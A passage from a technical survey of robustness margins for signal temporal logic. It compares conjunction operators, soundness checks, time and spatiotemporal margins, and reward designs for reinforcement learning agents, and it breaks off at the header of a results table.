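Differentiating both ends at x = r gives s² = s, so s is 0 or 1, which contradicts s = 1/2. The minimum avoids the contradiction because it has no single slope there. Its slope is 0 when one part rises and 1 when that part falls.

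Without associativity, brackets that make no difference to the verdict change the score. Under AGM, the parts 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give three different results:

| How the formula groups the parts | AGM margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 and 0.9, as one list | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| (0.1 and 0.1) and 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 and (0.1 and 0.9) | 0.26 | 0.1 |

The brackets implicitly weight the parts. In the second row, the last part counts about as much as the other two together. Two tools can therefore give the same run different scores if one parses "a and b and c" as a list and the other parses it as nested pairs. Splitting one requirement into four predicates, such as the four sides of a rectangular region, also gives it more weight if all four go in the main list.

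Another awkward consequence of the six properties is that raising one part can lower the score. Consider the parts −1 and a. At a = −1 the score is −1, and by shadow-lifting it rises as a rises. But as a grows without limit, the score must return to −1, because the score must follow the smallest part one for one when that part is close to zero, and by scale invariance, making the other parts very large is equivalent to bringing the smallest part close to zero.

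Varnai and Dimarogonas accept this and construct an operator with all six properties. When every part is positive, it is a weighted average in which part a has the weight

e^(−ν(a − a_min)/a_min),

where a_min is the smallest part. Failing formulas get a similar average that always stays negative. As the parameter ν grows, the operator approaches the minimum. With their setting of ν = 3, it compares with the others as follows:

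| Margin of "and" | Parts 0.1 and 0.2 | Parts 0.1 and 0.9 | Parts −0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.100 | 0.100 | −0.100 |
| AGM | 0.149 | 0.446 | −0.050 |
| Generalised mean, p = 1 | 0.141 | 0.300 | −0.071 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 0.105 | 0.100 | −0.100 |

In the last row, raising the second part from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the score from 0.105 to 0.100.

They tested the operator on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two small discs, visiting each at least once every 4 seconds. There were two natural routes, but the robot was too slow for one of them. A learning algorithm searched for a solution 25 times with each margin and each level of guidance from a feedback controller. The table gives the share of runs that found a feasible solution:

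| Margin | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, the new operator reached satisfaction 20% to 25% faster than the minimum. But without guidance, it settled on the wrong route more often than the minimum did. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that AGM did badly because it has a jump and rewards large improvements too much. They also print AGM's rule for failing formulas with the positive parts in place of the negative ones. If this is more than a misprint, they did not test AGM as its inventors defined it.

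### A soundness check and a counterexample

With so many operators available, it is easy to combine them into a margin with the wrong sign. Chen and colleagues provide conditions for checking each operator separately. They split a margin into a positive part, which measures satisfaction, and a negative part, which measures violation. For a sound semantics, at least one of the two is always zero. The main conditions are:

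- A predicate has a positive part only if its function is above zero, and a violation only if its function is below zero.
- The positive part of "and" is zero if either part has a positive part of zero. The minimum and the product meet this condition, but a sum does not.
- The violation of "and" is zero if neither part has a violation. The maximum and the sum both meet this condition.
- For "eventually", the positive part is zero if it is zero at every moment, and the violation is zero if it is zero at any moment.

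"Until" combines these rules. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that any semantics meeting all the conditions is sound. They call the conditions necessary in their abstract, but they prove only that the conditions are sufficient.

When they tried to fit the cumulative margin into this framework, one case failed. Consider the signal 1, 3, −5 and the formula "x ≥ 0 until x ≥ 2" over all three samples. The formula is true, because x reaches 3 at the second sample without having been negative. The cumulative margin computes the violation as follows:

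| Sample | x | Largest violation of x ≥ 0 so far | Violation of x ≥ 2 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

It then adds up the last column and gets 8, although the zero at the second sample shows that the formula holds. "Not" turns a violation into a positive part, so the false formula "not (x ≥ 0 until x ≥ 2)" gets a positive part of 8, which contradicts the original paper's soundness theorem. Chen and colleagues propose using the smallest entry in the column instead, here 0, as the standard semantics does. With this change, the positive part can still accumulate over time, but the margin is no longer smooth, and satisfaction and violation are computed by different rules.

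### Comparisons on test problems

The framework also let Chen and colleagues run different semantics in the same falsification tool, Breach. They used five problems: keeping a car below 100 mph, keeping an engine's air-fuel ratio within limits, keeping a projectile out of a small area, and steering a vehicle around an obstacle with either a single turn or eleven successive commands. The table gives the number of simulations before the first violation, with a limit of 500 for the first four problems and 1,000 for the last:

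| Semantics | Car speed | Fuel control | Projectile | Single turn | Eleven commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 352 |
| Min-max with smoothed predicates | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 352 |
| Sum-min | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 365 |
| Sum-product | 397 | 63 | 359 | 53 | 560 |
| Sign only | 205 | 63 | 127 | 178 | 560 |
| Cumulative | none | none | none | none | none |

Sum-min, one of the new combinations, keeps the minimum for the positive part of "and" and "always" but uses a sum for "or" and "eventually". Sum-product replaces that minimum with a product. "Sign only" returns +100 or −100, so it carries no more information than the verdict.

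The identical rows arise because the optimiser, Nelder-Mead, uses no gradients and chooses its next step by comparing which inputs scored lower. The smoothed predicates change the scores but not their order, so the search takes the same steps. On the car-speed problem, sum-min returns the same number as min-max until the car breaks the limit. A test with a gradient-based optimiser could separate these semantics better.

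Products sometimes became so large or small that they reached the limits of the computer's arithmetic. The cumulative margin changed during the search but stayed positive, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its unsoundness was the cause. Their implementation defines "always p" as "not eventually not p", so "always" has the same error as in the counterexample, and a long stretch of good behaviour can outweigh a brief violation.

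In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues repeated part of an earlier comparison, using nine requirements on an automatic transmission and ten runs of up to 300 simulations for each requirement. They found violations in 89 of the 90 runs with sum-min, 87 with min-max, 79 with sign only and 75 with sum-product. Ranked by successful runs and then by number of simulations, sum-min did best on four requirements, sign only on two, and min-max, sum-product and an additive rule based on valued Booleans on one each. They advise engineers to try several semantics.

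An older comparison on a robot task also found no margin that was best overall. Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, simulated a seven-joint arm whose hand had to visit three regions, after 3 to 4, 8 to 10 and 13 to 15 seconds. They tested six margins with two gradient-free optimisers, Bayesian optimisation and the evolutionary method CMA-ES. The optimisers adjusted nine numbers that set the duration and end position of three movements. Each experiment normally had 60 trials, though some ran longer.

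| Margin | Bayesian: successful trials | Bayesian: first success | CMA-ES: successful trials | CMA-ES: first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 12.7% | trial 75 | 1.7% | trial 58 |
| Log-sum-exp | 10.0% | trial 68 | 5.0% | trial 48 |
| Gilpin and colleagues | 29.9% | trial 33 | 3.5% | trial 32 |
| Combined space and time | 9.9% | trial 85 | 0% | never |
| AGM | 20.0% | trial 39 | 3.7% | trial 50 |
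| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 27.4% | trial 51 | 6.7% | trial 29 |

AGM did better than min-max with both optimisers, but Dhonthi and colleagues found its normalisation awkward because the limits of an arm's workspace are hard to determine. The CMA-ES success rates of 1.7% and 6.7% correspond to only one and four successes in 60 trials. Each trial took about 25 minutes. The paper reports no repeated experiments, so chance could account for much of the difference between these rates.

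### When averaging hides a large violation

Halder and colleagues object to averaging across requirements. Suppose one part of an "and" has a margin of −100 and the other just holds, with a margin of 0.1. With the setting they use, a margin based on the power mean (also called the generalised mean) is −50. This is half the actual violation, and a reader can't tell from it whether one requirement failed badly or both failed moderately.

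The dilution gets worse as the formula gets longer. If nine parts hold and one has margin −100, averaging the violations gives −10, so adding easy requirements makes the same failure look milder. Other operators dilute less because they are closer to the minimum, but for the same reason they give less credit for improvements to parts other than the worst one. For the original pair, the generalised mean of Uzun and colleagues gives about −71 with p = 1 and −93 with p = 5, and the operator of Varnai and Dimarogonas gives about −97 with ν = 3.

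Halder and colleagues accept averaging for a single requirement of the form "always p", where it combines the size of a violation with its duration. They object to mixing time with differences between requirements. They therefore combine size and duration within each predicate and keep the exact minimum and maximum for the rest of the formula.

But the minimum does not show how many requirements are violated. It is −60 whether one of ten requirements has margin −60 and the rest hold, or all ten have margin −60. The average violation, counting satisfied requirements as zero, is −6 in the first case and −60 in the second. A planner or learning agent that cannot yet fix the worst violation gets no credit under the minimum for fixing the other nine.

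The average and the minimum can also rank failing runs in opposite orders. With two requirements, one run might have margins of −100 and 0.1, and another −60 and −60. The first run has the higher average, about −50 against −60, but the second has the higher minimum. If the −100 means hitting a pedestrian, ranking by the average is wrong. But if the margins measure discomfort in a heated room during two different hours, one bad hour may well be preferable to two fairly bad ones.

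When some plan satisfies every requirement, a planner can avoid this choice as Lindemann and Dimarogonas do, by using constraints to rule out violations and the average only to rank the remaining plans. Halder and colleagues plan for situations where no plan satisfies every requirement, so an averaged score would directly affect the size of the violation in the car's plan.

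## Measuring how early, how late and how long

A margin in km/h shows how far the speed dropped but not when. Suppose a vehicle must slow to 20 km/h or less within 5 seconds. One run reaches 20 km/h after 1 second and another after 4.5 seconds, and both are steady at 15 km/h by the deadline. Both have a margin of 5 km/h, although a delay of one second would make only the second run fail. Averaging over time makes the score respond to duration, but it combines seconds and km/h into a single number, and the reader can't recover either from it.

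### Time margins

Donzé and Maler proposed measuring time separately. In *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues worked out what such measures guarantee. The time margin of a predicate depends only on when the predicate is true. The left time margin at time t is how long the predicate keeps its current truth value after t, and the right time margin is how long it has already had that value before t. Both are counted as positive if the predicate is true at t and negative if it is false.

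The names "left" and "right" refer to the direction the signal shifts along the time axis. If everything happens early, the signal shifts left, and values from later moments arrive at t. The left margin therefore measures tolerance to early events, and the right margin tolerance to delays.

Suppose a gate is open from second 2 to second 5 and closed at all other times, with one sample per second:

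| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Left time margin | −1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Right time margin | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

At second 3, the left margin is 2 and the right margin is 1, so the gate would still be open at that moment if it ran up to 2 seconds early or 1 second late. As with spatial margins, a margin of zero does not show whether the condition holds. The left margin is 0 at second 5, when the gate is open, and also at second 1, when it is closed. Zeros are common in sampled data because the left margin is zero at the last sample before every change.

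The usual min-max rules then give the time margin of a formula. "The gate is open at seconds 3 and 4" has a left margin of 1, the smaller of 2 and 1. In the speed example, "eventually" takes the largest right margin in the window, which occurs at the deadline. By then the first run has been at or below 20 km/h for 4 seconds and the second for half a second, so each could be delayed by that much and still meet the deadline. But a run that stayed at 19.9 km/h would score as well as one at 15 km/h, since a time margin doesn't measure how far the values are from the threshold.

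### Shifting signals together or separately

These rules let each predicate shift by a different amount. Suppose a vehicle is in the gateway at seconds 3 and 4, and the requirement is that the gate is always open or the vehicle is clear of it. The left margins are:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open | −1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Vehicle clear | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
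| Open or clear (larger value) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

The "always" operator takes the smallest value in the last row, so the margin is 1 second. The gate, the vehicle or both can be a second early without harm. If only the gate is 2 seconds early, it closes on the vehicle. If both are early by the same amount, however large, the gate is still open when the vehicle arrives.

Rodionova and colleagues compute the margin for joint shifts directly from the times at which the whole formula is true or false. On sampled signals, a joint margin of r means that the verdict stays the same for any shift of up to r samples and changes at r + 1. The margin for separate shifts guarantees the same verdict for every combination of shifts up to r, but larger shifts may also leave it unchanged. In continuous time, both guarantees cover only shifts smaller than r. The separate margin is never larger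 in magnitude than the joint one. The two are equal when a satisfied formula contains only "and" and "always" over predicates or their negations.

The joint margin takes less computation to optimise, and it suits a system in which one late start delays everything. A system whose parts have separate controllers, such as a gate and a vehicle, needs the separate margin. The separate margin may still miss some delays, because it shifts predicates rather than the underlying signals. If only one of two drones is late, the distance between them changes in a way that shifting a distance predicate in time may not capture.

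Logs of events need a slightly different measure because they record when something happened, not a quantity that evolves. Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues (2026), in *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, consider a response that must follow a request after 10 to 20 time units. The margin is the distance to the nearer end of this window, so responses after 11, 17 and 15 units have margins of 1, 3 and 5. They prove that the margin changes by at most the sum of all the errors in the timestamps. With a margin of 5, the requirement is therefore guaranteed to hold if the errors total less than 5. If the request comes 3 units later and the response 3 units earlier, the errors total 6, the gap shrinks from 15 to 9, and the requirement fails.

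### Tolerating both kinds of disturbance at once

Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, allow for errors in both values and timing, whereas a spatial margin assumes perfect timing and a time margin assumes perfect values. A run can tolerate a pair (a, b) if it still satisfies the requirement after each component of the signal shifts independently by up to b time steps, early or late, and the values then change by up to a at every moment. Spatiotemporal robustness is the set of tolerable pairs for which no other tolerable pair has one number larger and the other at least as large.

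For a small example, suppose the gate swings outwards at second 3, and the vehicle must be at least 2 m away at that moment. The table gives d − 2 in metres for three runs:

| Run | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s | Best tolerable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | (4 m, 0 s) and (1 m, 1 s) |
| S | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | (2 m, 2 s) |
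| T | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | (1 m, 1 s) |

For run R, a timing error of 1 second can shift the value from second 2 or 4 to the critical moment, which leaves a spatial margin of only 1 m. Quoting the run's spatial margin of 4 m next to its time margin of 1 second would wrongly suggest that it can tolerate errors of both sizes at once.

R and S both rank above T because they tolerate every error that T does, and more. Neither R nor S ranks above the other, because only R tolerates an error of 4 m and only S tolerates an error of 2 seconds. Choosing between them requires estimating how large the timing and distance errors are likely to be.

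For a whole formula, "and" and "always" keep the pairs that every part tolerates, while "or" and "eventually" keep those that at least one part tolerates. Like the recursive spatial margin, this procedure can leave out tolerable pairs but never includes an intolerable one. A run that violates the requirement has an empty set, so the measure cannot rank failures or guide a search for a repair. The measure also uses a single number a to bound all spatial errors, so the scale problem returns if the signal mixes metres with km/h.

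Schön and Lindemann tested the method on a simulated flight of an F-16 fighter jet. The jet had to avoid a no-fly zone, be clear of a threat corridor from time step 581 onwards, and climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800 feet within a set period. The climb left the least room for spatial errors when timing errors were below 30 steps, and the corridor requirement left the least from 30 steps onwards. An ordinary spatial margin corresponds to a timing error of zero, so it would have reflected only the climb. The program took 53 seconds for the no-fly zone and 17 for the other two requirements.

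Their other case is a recording from the Waymo Open Dataset in which a vehicle drives over a crossing moments before a pedestrian steps onto it. The two had to stay at least 1 m apart. Each additional step of timing error reduced the tolerable position error by nearly the same amount, but that amount was not proportional to the relative speed of the vehicle and the pedestrian. When they held the pedestrian at a fixed position on the pavement, the trade-off was no longer linear.

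### One number with a weight for time

A planner that compares hundreds of candidate trajectories can't easily work with sets that leave some of them unranked. Halder and colleagues, whose planner handles requirements in order of priority, therefore put distance and time into a single number for each predicate. At time step t, its size is the largest value of

w · τ/K + |f(t + τ)|

over all τ for which the predicate keeps its current truth value from t to t + τ. K is the number of steps in the plan, and the sign shows whether the predicate is true or false. They call this space-left-time robustness.

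The weight w is an exchange rate: a violation that lasts for the whole plan counts as much as one that is w units deeper. Consider three cars that leave their lane during a plan of 10 steps:

| Time outside the lane | Spatial margin | Space-left-time, w = 1 | Space-left-time, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m outside for 3 steps | −1 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| 1 m outside for 8 steps | −1 | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| 2 m outside for 1 step | −2 | −2 | −2 |

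The combined measure gives the first two cars different scores, but the order of the second and third depends on w. Shallow violations score better when w is small, and short ones score better when it is large.

Halder and colleagues say that w is easy to tune because it depends only on the range of the predicate's values, but in their driving experiments they set w to 15 for every predicate, even though some predicates measured distances and others speeds or accelerations. Their plans had 15 steps of 0.2 seconds, so one more second outside the lane counted as much as being 5 m further out. Dividing by K makes the score independent of the sampling rate, but doubling the length of the plan halves the weight of each second.

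One study compared several measures on 21 hand-made trajectories for passing a broken-down vehicle, once before the car left its lane and once while it was outside. When the car was outside, all 11 trajectories that turned back towards the lane had the same spatial margin, because their worst point was the car's starting position. The margin therefore did not reflect how quickly they returned. A time margin that allows for shifts in both directions did worse. Before the manoeuvre, it gave the same value to the seven trajectories that stayed in the lane. During the manoeuvre, it distinguished only the three that brought the car completely back.

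Space-left-time robustness distinguished the trajectories well in both situations. So did a power-mean margin and an older measure that combines the severity of a violation with its duration. The test supports combining severity and duration, but it doesn't show which way of combining them is best. It also used only one requirement, so it doesn't address the main objection to the power mean, which concerns formulas that join several requirements.

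The driving scenario was a simulated left turn at a busy junction, with an ambulance approaching from behind. The car replanned 70 times under 12 requirements. With every measure except the two-sided time margin, it moved to the right to let the ambulance pass and then returned to its lane. With the time margin, it drove off the road and did not come back. A likely reason is that a car 10 cm outside its lane and one 10 m outside get the same time margin if neither can return within the 3-second plan. Starting to return would then not improve the margin.

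This was only one scenario, and Halder and colleagues did not compare the quality of the other paths, which they say depends heavily on the settings. Planning took slightly longer with the combined measure, averaging 377 milliseconds over 1,750 scenarios, compared with 355 milliseconds with the spatial margin.

### Requirements on total duration

Space-left-time robustness measures one uninterrupted stretch at a time. A car that leaves its lane five times for 3 steps each gets the same score as a car that leaves once for 3 steps, if it goes equally far out each time. Some requirements limit the total time instead. For example, the electrical standard IEEE 1547-2018 allows small generators connected to the grid to push the voltage above 1.7 times its nominal peak for a total of at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute.

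Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator for such cases, which requires a formula to hold for at least a given total time within a window. To express an upper limit, the operator is applied to the opposite condition. For example, allowing the voltage to be at or above 1.7 for at most 1.6 milliseconds of every minute means requiring it to stay below 1.7 for at least 59,998.4 milliseconds. Ordinary STL can express this for sampled signals by listing every combination of samples that would be enough, although Chen, Zhang and colleagues write that it cannot. The list quickly becomes too long to use, since even "at least 4 of 7 samples" needs 35 combinations.

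If the formula must hold at at least n samples, the operator's margin is the nth largest of the formula's margins in the window. The min-max rules would give the same value if the requirement were written out as a list of every possible set of n samples. In an example from Chen and colleagues, x must exceed 1 at 4 or more of 7 samples, and the values of x − 1 are 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. The fourth largest is 3 (they print 4), so the verdict stays the same if x changes by less than 3 at each sample.

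This margin is in the units of x, not in seconds. In the example, x exceeds 1 at six samples, two more than necessary, but the margin would still be 3 if the three smallest values were all −1 and there were no samples to spare. An engineer who wants to know how much of the permitted time a run has used must also count the samples.

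## Training a reinforcement learning agent on the margin

A planner can raise the margin because it has a model that predicts the trajectory. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to maximize the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode, usually with later rewards discounted slightly.

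Rewarding an agent with the current margin at each step can train it to violate a requirement that must always hold, because the agent maximises the sum of the margins, while the requirement's margin is the smallest of them. Suppose a vehicle must always keep its distance. A run with margins of 5, 5 and −1 at three successive steps violates the requirement but receives a total reward of 9. A run with margins of 1, 1 and 1 satisfies it but receives only 3, so training favours the first run.

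Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe two further mismatches. The margin of the whole requirement is undefined until the run is long enough to evaluate it, so there is no definite reward to give after the first action. The best action also depends on more than the current state, whereas standard algorithms assume the Markov property, that the current state contains everything from the past that affects future states and rewards. If x must exceed 3 at some point and is now 2, an agent with one step left has to move towards 3, while an agent with many steps left can do something else first. If x must then stay above 3 for a while, the best action also depends on how long x has been there.

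### Paying the margin at the end of an episode

The simplest design gives the agent zero reward until the last step, then a reward equal to the margin. Without discounting, the return equals the margin, so the two runs above have returns of −1 and 1. The agent still needs some form of memory, such as a recurrent neural network, to choose its actions well.

*Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (Curry and Speranzon, 2026) uses this design for a small video game. The agent had to be in a green square at some time between steps 92 and 165, and in a second version it also had to avoid a red one. At the end of each episode, after about 195 steps, it received the margin, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Its network saw the current image and the previous 10. The green square was filled in only while the time window was open, so the image showed when a visit would count.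 The paper studies the network's internal representations and gives no success rate.

An agent rewarded only with the final margin gets little information about which of its 195 actions helped. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) tested this reward in *TGPO* on ten requirements for a simulated point robot. Their agent succeeded in about 12% of tests, even though its state included the time and a record of its progress. Kapoor and colleagues instead learn a model of the system and plan with it. Meng and colleagues note that this approach places fewer restrictions on the formula, but that errors in the learned model accumulate over long runs.

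### Adding recent history to the state

Aksaray and colleagues make the margin fit a standard algorithm, Q-learning, in two steps. They consider requirements of the form "always p" or "eventually p", where p may itself contain time windows. First, they replace the current state with a short history of the latest

τ = ⌈h/Δt⌉ + 1

states, where h is how far ahead p looks, Δt is the time step and the brackets mean rounding up. Each history is just long enough to determine a margin r for p.

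Second, they approximate the minimum or maximum of these margins with log-sum-exp and drop the logarithm, which leaves a sum of rewards:

reward for "eventually p" = e^(β·r)

reward for "always p" = −e^(−β·r)

Here β is the sharpness parameter. With β = 1, the run with margins 5, 5 and −1 earns −2.73 and the run with margins 1, 1 and 1 earns −1.10, so the run whose margins are all positive now correctly earns more.

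Dropping the logarithm is harmless when each policy always produces the same run, but not when outcomes are random. Aksaray and colleagues bound the loss from the approximation, but their proof assumes that the policy with the highest expected sum also has the highest expected logarithm of that sum. That can fail because exponentials give extreme outcomes enormous weight. For an "eventually" requirement with their setting of β = 50, a policy that achieves a margin of 1.5 in 1% of runs and −1 in the rest gets a far higher average reward than one that always achieves 1. For "always", the same effect gives the most weight to the agent's worst runs.

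The history also makes the learning problem larger. In one experiment, a grid of 16 cells had 676 possible three-step histories, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the history. When Meng and colleagues tested this method, it succeeded in 84% of tests on the point robot, close to the 88% of their own method, but did much worse on four more complex robots and on longer tasks. They also describe a less computationally demanding design by Venkataraman and colleagues, which replaces the full history with flags for the parts of the formula that the agent has satisfied. Both designs handle formulas with at most two layers of temporal operators.

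### Shaping rewards from partial margins

Reward shaping gives the agent guidance before the final result is known. One method is to reward the agent at every step with the margin of the run so far, which for "always" is the lowest margin up to that point. This teaches the agent that late violations reduce its total reward much less than early ones, even when the final margin is the same. For example, a run with margins 5, 5 and −1 and a run with margins −1, 5 and 5 both have a final margin of −1, but the first earns 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 in total, while the second earns −1 at every step, or −3 in total.

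Rewarding the agent at each step with the change in the running margin avoids this. The first run's rewards are then 5, 0 and −6, which add up to its margin of −1. The second run's rewards also add up to its margin. This method requires an undiscounted return and a state that includes the running margin, since the next reward depends on it.

Meng and colleagues instead divide the task into subgoals with fixed times. Take the requirement "eventually reach A and eventually reach B, both within 160 steps". Their method, TGPO, proposes a schedule, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, and gives it to the agent as an extra input. The agent's state also contains the time, the number of subgoals it has reached and a record of any broken constraints. For most of the robots, the reward at each step is

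The agent's reward is half the margin of the current subgoal, plus 20 if the agent reaches a subgoal. It gains another 20 if it has reached all the subgoals without breaking a constraint, and loses 3 if it has broken one.

The agent also gets the margin of the full formula at the last step. During training, a second network learns to predict each schedule's return, and the method uses these predictions to find promising schedules.

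The developers removed parts of this design to see how much each contributed on the point robot:

| State includes | Reward includes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time and progress | Final margin | 12% |
| Time and progress | Final margin, constraint penalty | 47% |
| Time and progress | Final margin, constraint penalty, subgoal bonus | 50% |
| Time and progress | Final margin, constraint penalty, subgoal margin | 85% |
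| Time | Final margin, constraint penalty, subgoal margin | 48% |
| Neither | Final margin, constraint penalty, subgoal margin | 11% |
| Everything | Everything | 89% |

The agent needed both memory and frequent rewards. The most useful addition to the reward was a margin that covered only one predicate at a time.

The full comparison covered a point robot, a wheeled robot, a robot arm, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot, with ten requirements for each. The baselines included a recurrent network trained on the final margin, an evolutionary method, training by gradients through a smooth margin, and the two methods that add history or flags to the state. TGPO succeeded in 86% of tests on the quadrotor and 62% on the four-legged robot, where most baselines stayed below 10%. The baselines had an advantage in testing, because they kept the highest-margin result of ten attempts from each starting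 position, while TGPO had one attempt. However, TGPO does not handle "or" or requirements of the form "always eventually", such as returning to a charging station every ten minutes. Meng and colleagues tested it with up to five adjustable times and don't know how well it works with more.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small state machine that tracks progress through a task and sets the reward accordingly. For "fetch the key, then open the door", it has one state for each stage and moves to the next state when the agent completes a stage. The agent observes both its surroundings and the machine's state, so it doesn't need memory to track whether it has the key.

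Gómez Ruiz and colleagues build reward machines by hand and use STL formulas as the events that trigger a change of state. They tested the key task on grids of different sizes, with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, as the baseline. The agent earned up to 1 for success, depending on speed, and 0 for failure. On a 7 × 7 grid, both methods averaged 0.97. On a 12 × 12 grid, the agent with the reward machine averaged 0.98 and plain PPO averaged 0.20, which corresponds to one success in five training runs.

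In Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' second task, a cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. The machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart had reached A, and 10 while it was in B. Some agents learned to stay near A and received a total of about 800, although completing the task would have yielded about 3,000. The researchers described this behaviour in STL as staying on the left for 300 consecutive steps, starting between steps 100 and 200, and ended the episode whenever it occurred. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000. This fix works only if the engineer has noticed the unwanted behaviour and can describe it.

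*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) derives the reward machine from the formula automatically. The method first translates the formula into an automaton with clocks, which can track several obligations at once and start a new clock for each deadline. The agent's state includes the clock readings and a probability for each location the automaton might be in. At each step, the machine gives a fixed reward multiplied by the total probability of the acceptable locations.

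The probabilities come from the predicate margins, which the machine treats as noisy readings. In one example, a robot must eventually reach the region between 3 and 5 and from then on must return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. At position 3.1 the predicate's margin is 0.1, and the machine adds 0.5 to get a probability of 0.6 that the robot is inside. It assigns half of the remaining 0.4 to a new clock for the return and half to continued monitoring. The acceptable locations have a total probability of 0.8, so the robot receives a reward of 0.08 out of a possible 0.1. Once the robot is at least 0.5 inside the region, the probability is 1, and moving further in does not increase the reward.

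With suitable discounting, the highest possible return is 1, and Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy that achieves it satisfies the requirement with probability 1. Lower returns are harder to interpret because if the robot misses one deadline, it loses only that deadline's share of the reward, even though it has failed the whole requirement.

The reward machine was tested on five simulated systems, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. In the easier task, a position signal had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The harder task also required the signal to return to the central region within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The baselines used PPO with the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values, or with a recurrent network, and received the formula's current margin as a reward at every step. On the easier task, the reward machine quickly reached a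 satisfaction rate of 100% and beat the baselines on every system except one robot arm, where they were competitive. On the harder task, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machine reached rates at or near 100%.

Bozkurt and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without a table of final rates. They smoothed the curves by taking the highest value in a window, which makes every method look somewhat better than it was. They compared the reward machine with margins added up step by step, but not with a margin given only at the end or with the subgoals of Meng and colleagues.

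A version of the machine that used only the truth of each predicate generally had about the same satisfaction rates, but its margins were usually smaller. In these tasks, then, using the size of the margin helped the agents satisfy the requirement by a wider margin, but hardly more often.

### Tubes around a desired path

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, remove the formula from training altogether. Before training starts, they compute a tube, which is a region that moves and changes shape over time such that any trajectory inside it satisfies the requirement. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius R(t), the reward is

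k · (R(t) − distance from x to c(t)),

where k is a positive constant. The reward is highest at the centre and negative outside. Since the tube already accounts for the order and timing of the task, the agent only needs to know its current state and the time.

Jagabathula and colleagues trained agents for three simulated robots. A wheeled robot had to stay in one area from second 15 to second 20 and reach another between seconds 33 and 35, while avoiding obstacles. A cart had to swing up a pole within 5 seconds, keep it upright and visit two regions at set times. A spacecraft had to pass through one of two regions and then reach a third. Computing the tubes took about a minute or less, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. They show example trajectories that satisfy the requirements but report no success rates. Their main comparison with earlier methods covers features rather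 than results. For the spacecraft, they also compared the agent's control inputs with those of an existing tube controller, and only the existing controller exceeded the permitted limit.

The tube reward still adds up over time, so a long stretch near the centre can outweigh a brief exit. For box-shaped tubes, it also adds up over the dimensions. With equal weights, a robot 0.8 m inside the tube in one direction and 0.3 m outside it in the other still earns +0.5. The cart left its tube slightly between 10 and 12 seconds. Jagabathula and colleagues see the agent's ability to recover where some other controllers would fail as an advantage, but acknowledge that even a brief exit could cause a collision. However, leaving the tube doesn't always violate the requirement, because the tube covers only some of the acceptable trajectories. If the tube goes through the first of the spacecraft's two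 regions, the agent loses reward for taking an equally valid route through the second.

### Expected margin and probability of satisfaction

When outcomes are random, training an agent to maximise its expected margin can favour a policy that violates the requirement more often. Suppose one policy always achieves a margin of +0.1, and another achieves +5 in 90% of runs and −1 in the rest. The second has a higher expected margin, 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4, although it violates the requirement in 10% of runs and the first never does. Its expected margin would still be higher if it succeeded in only 19% of runs. Bozkurt and colleagues give this as their reason for maximising the probability of satisfaction instead.

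Yet agents trained on the margin have sometimes satisfied requirements more often than agents trained on the probability. Aksaray and colleagues compared the two objectives in grid worlds with random movement errors, as did Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*. Within each task, both agents trained for the same number of episodes:

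| Task | Trained on probability: satisfaction rate | Mean margin | Trained on margin: satisfaction rate | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
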